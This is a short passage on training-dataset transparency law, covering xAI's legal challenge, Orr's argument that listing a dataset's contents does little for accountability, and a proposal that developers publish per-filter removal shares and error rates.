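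The law took effect in January 2026, and xAI is challenging it in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), a federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. Orr argues that even a more detailed list of a dataset's contents would do little for accountability, because it wouldn't explain why the developer chose them.

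Reasons would help, but outsiders also need to know how well a filter works. A developer could publish the share of pages each filter removed for each language and topic, along with the sample sizes and error rates from a hand check, without revealing the word list or the classifier.
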